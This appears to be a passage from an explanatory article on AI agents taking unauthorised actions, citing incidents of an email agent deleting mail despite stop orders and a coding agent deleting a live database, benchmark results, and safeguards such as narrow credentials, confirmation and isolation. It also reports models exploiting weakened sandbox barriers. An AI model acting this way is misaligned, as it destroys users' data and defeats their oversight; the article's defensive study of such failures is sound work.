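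All of this comes from Yue's own posts, and the reports differ on how much she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that it tried to delete emails. The database also records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. Those messages were also instructions, and the agent didn't follow them. Anyone who runs an agent needs a way to shut down the program itself, preferably remotely.

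### How often agents exceed their authority

Two incidents can't show how common such failures are. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases and used them to build a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, published in October. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user didn't authorise. In one task, the user wanted the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

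Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning in three frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of them, the agent took at least one unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. Successful runs were about as likely as runs overall to include an unauthorised action, at 19.1%.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks to tempt the agent. Each task contains some pressure, such as a vague instruction, a convenient shortcut or a forged approval, and the test environment deliberately leaves the unauthorised action possible. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go too far in one of them, but results from such tasks don't support that for ordinary use, where the rate could be far lower. The benchmark may also miss some failures, because it counts only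 actions listed in advance and ends each run after about five minutes.

More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Reasoning helped a lot when Camassa and Shiller tested models against contrary examples, but there the user stated the rule outright, so a model could restate it in its trace. In AuthorizationBench the agent often has to infer where its authority ends, and longer reasoning may not supply the missing information.

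Higher stakes didn't clearly reduce unauthorised actions either. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents took the unauthorised action 17.9% of the time when it would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to more unauthorised actions (23.5%) than text planted by an attacker (17.6%). A developer who defends only against attackers would therefore miss many unauthorised actions.

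Agents exceeded their limits in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. The gap remained after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to see. Agents that asked still exceeded their limits in some runs even though the "user" was a second model that answered every question and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal.

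### What stating the limits achieves

In many of these tasks the user never said what was off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measures the effect of stating such limits. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five.

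Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 76 tasks, identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. They ran both in Claude Code with three different models. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did something out of scope.

| Model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

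Adding one paragraph eliminated at least three-quarters of the failures for every model. That is a large effect for an instruction, but it did not guarantee compliance. Two of the models still broke the stated limits in three of 76 runs. The third had no failures in 76 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%.

The effect may also be much smaller on other tasks. When the benchmark varied the phrasing, the files and several other features together, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The rates themselves are probably somewhat too high, since a person who rechecked 50 verdicts disagreed with about a quarter of those against the agent.

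*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, used software that learned which kinds of task most often led each agent to exceed its scope, then ran more of them. Agents exceeded their scope in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. As the paper says, this measures how often the method can provoke the behaviour, not how often it happens in ordinary use. The choice of framework explained 56% of the variation between combinations of model and framework, the choice of model explained 21%, and interactions between the two explained the rest.

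Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in the same four frameworks in both benchmarks:

| Framework | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands had the best result in the first paper but the worst in SNARE. The first paper credits OpenHands' low rate to the way it asks before continuing. SNARE also counted any unrequested change in the set of files as a failure, even one the user would have accepted, and it searched for the tasks on which each agent did worst. These differences may explain the reversal, but they also mean the two papers don't establish which framework is safest. A developer has to test the combination of model and framework they will use.

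### Narrow credentials

A prompt should state what the agent must not do, but irreversible actions also need a limit that holds when the agent ignores the prompt. The most direct one is a credential that doesn't permit the action. If the PocketOS token had been able to change only domain settings, Railway would have refused the deletion. Yue could have given her agent access to read and label emails but not delete them.

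The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where they can be used, but not which operations they allow. If PocketOS needed its token to manage the live service's domains, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. Crane asks for tokens to be limited by operation as well, which would have let PocketOS use one that could manage domains but not delete the database.

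Withholding a permission is also more dependable than listing forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them had weaknesses, depending on the kind of weakness tested. Lists of forbidden words fail in a similar way, because nobody can anticipate every route to the same result.

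Limiting an agent's access requires someone to work out in advance what the task needs, and an agent with too little access may stop halfway through an overnight job. People who face many requests also tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Someone who has widened an agent's access five times in a morning may grant it everything on the sixth. Agents can also get too much access without repeated requests. Abdelwahab says that the easiest route through Railway's own process produced a token with more access than the work needed.

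Credentials that expire are a partial remedy. Rashidi describes a system that issues permissions for one subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. The PocketOS token was long-lived and still worked when the agent found it.

### Read-only defaults

An agent with read-only access can look at files, emails and records but can't change them until someone gives it permission for a particular task. Yue wanted only suggestions, so this limit would have prevented the deletions and still let the agent do what she wanted. It would have prevented the PocketOS deletion too, if Railway had enforced it. A read-only mode in the coding tool is weaker protection, because the tool can have faults. Crane cites a Cursor team member who acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025 in a mode meant to restrict the agent.

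An agent that books travel or repairs software cannot do its job with read-only access. A developer can often compromise by letting the agent write to one folder and only read the others.

Agents can also do damage by reading files. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and opened a private finance file. In a SNARE task about moving a database, agents in all four frameworks copied live credentials into new files. Agents should therefore have access to private files and credentials only when the task requires it.

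A user who has to switch on an agent's write access several times an hour will probably get tired of doing so and leave it on. Software can switch it off at the end of each task, in case the user forgets.

### Confirmation outside the model

Yue's rule was a good one, but it existed only in the model's context. With an enforced confirmation, a program holds the tool call until a person approves it. If the mail service had held every deletion until Yue pressed a button, the agent's losing her instruction wouldn't have mattered. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't operate. Crane suggests having the person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email, though email would be a poor choice when the agent controls the inbox.

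Railway's dashboard already required confirmation for deletions, but its API didn't, and the agent used the API. A confirmation step therefore belongs in the service, where it covers every route to the action. The person approving also needs to understand what they are approving. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a long code. Someone shown that code might have approved the deletion thinking that the volume belonged to staging, which is the mistake the agent described. A message saying that the volume held the live database would have made accidental approval much less likely.

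Approval fatigue is the main weakness of requiring human approval. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. At ten seconds each, the requests take over half an hour a day to read, and a harmful one appears about every five days. If the reviewer gets bored and reads only one request in five, they will miss four out of five harmful ones. Now suppose only deletions, payments and publications need approval, and these come to four requests a day, including all the harmful ones. Reading them takes 40 seconds, and about one in 20 is harmful, which gives the reviewer a reason to pay attention.

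Many products don't offer this middle course. Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Zhang and colleagues mention fatigue from repeated confirmation requests as one way real users may differ from their simulated user.

Even a well-designed confirmation step causes delays. An agent that needs approval for a deletion at midnight has to wait until morning or work on something else, and for some jobs that delay removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

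### Reversible operations

A service can also make harmful actions reversible. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API erased them immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same delay to the API. With that delay, Crane could have restored the database almost at once, because he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Instead, he was still waiting after 30 hours to hear whether recovery was possible. An email service could similarly keep deleted emails in a folder that the agent has no permission to empty.

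Another method is to stage changes, collecting them without applying them. In Railway's dashboard, a user can review all the staged changes, discard some and apply the rest. This replaces many interruptions with a single review, although a tired reviewer can skim a long list of changes just as easily.

Software can also save the state of a system before the agent acts and restore it afterwards. Rashidi describes one such system that reversed every action it needed to in its own tests. Another saves and restores within a few milliseconds, which is fast enough that a developer has little reason to leave the feature off.

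These methods take up storage and temporarily keep data that somebody may want deleted. They also can't undo a payment, an email or the posting of a password on a public forum, so such actions still need confirmation, or the agent needs a credential that doesn't permit them.

Undo causes less approval fatigue because nobody has to approve actions beforehand, but someone has to notice the mistake in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour undo window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, and a company that shut for the weekend could have missed it. An automatic alert after every large deletion would help, as long as alerts are rare enough that people read them.

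### Separate backups and isolated environments

A backup protects data only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Crane complains that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable. A daily copy with another provider, under a credential the agent couldn't reach, would have reduced the loss from three months of bookings to a day's, though it wouldn't have stopped the deletion. An exported copy of her emails would also have reduced Yue's loss.

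Backups cost money to store, and someone has to practise restoring them. Automatic backups need no approvals, so approval fatigue hardly affects them, but people forget to check that they still work.

Isolation keeps the agent away from live data by running it on a separate machine, or in a sealed-off part of one, with test data and no live credentials. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked on the live system. Isolation would have stopped that deletion only if it had covered credentials as well as data.

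Yue's test inbox was an isolated environment too, and for weeks it kept her real emails safe. It failed as a test because it was so much smaller than the real one. She could have had the agent work on a full-sized copy and suggest changes, which a separate program would apply to the real inbox after she approved them.

Realistic copies take work to maintain, and they need protection if they contain personal data. The computing overhead of isolation can be modest. One system in Rashidi's review added less than 30% on most of the requests tested. Isolation can also have flaws. The same review describes a benchmark in which researchers deliberately weakened the barriers around an agent, and capable models found and exploited the weaknesses. Developers should keep the isolating software up to date and avoid giving the isolated agent any credential whose misuse they couldn't tolerate.

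An agent in an isolated environment can work for hours without asking permission, so its user has far fewer requests to read. The user still has to decide whether to move the finished work into the live system. If they approve that step without checking the work, a deletion the agent made in the isolated copy will also happen in the live system.
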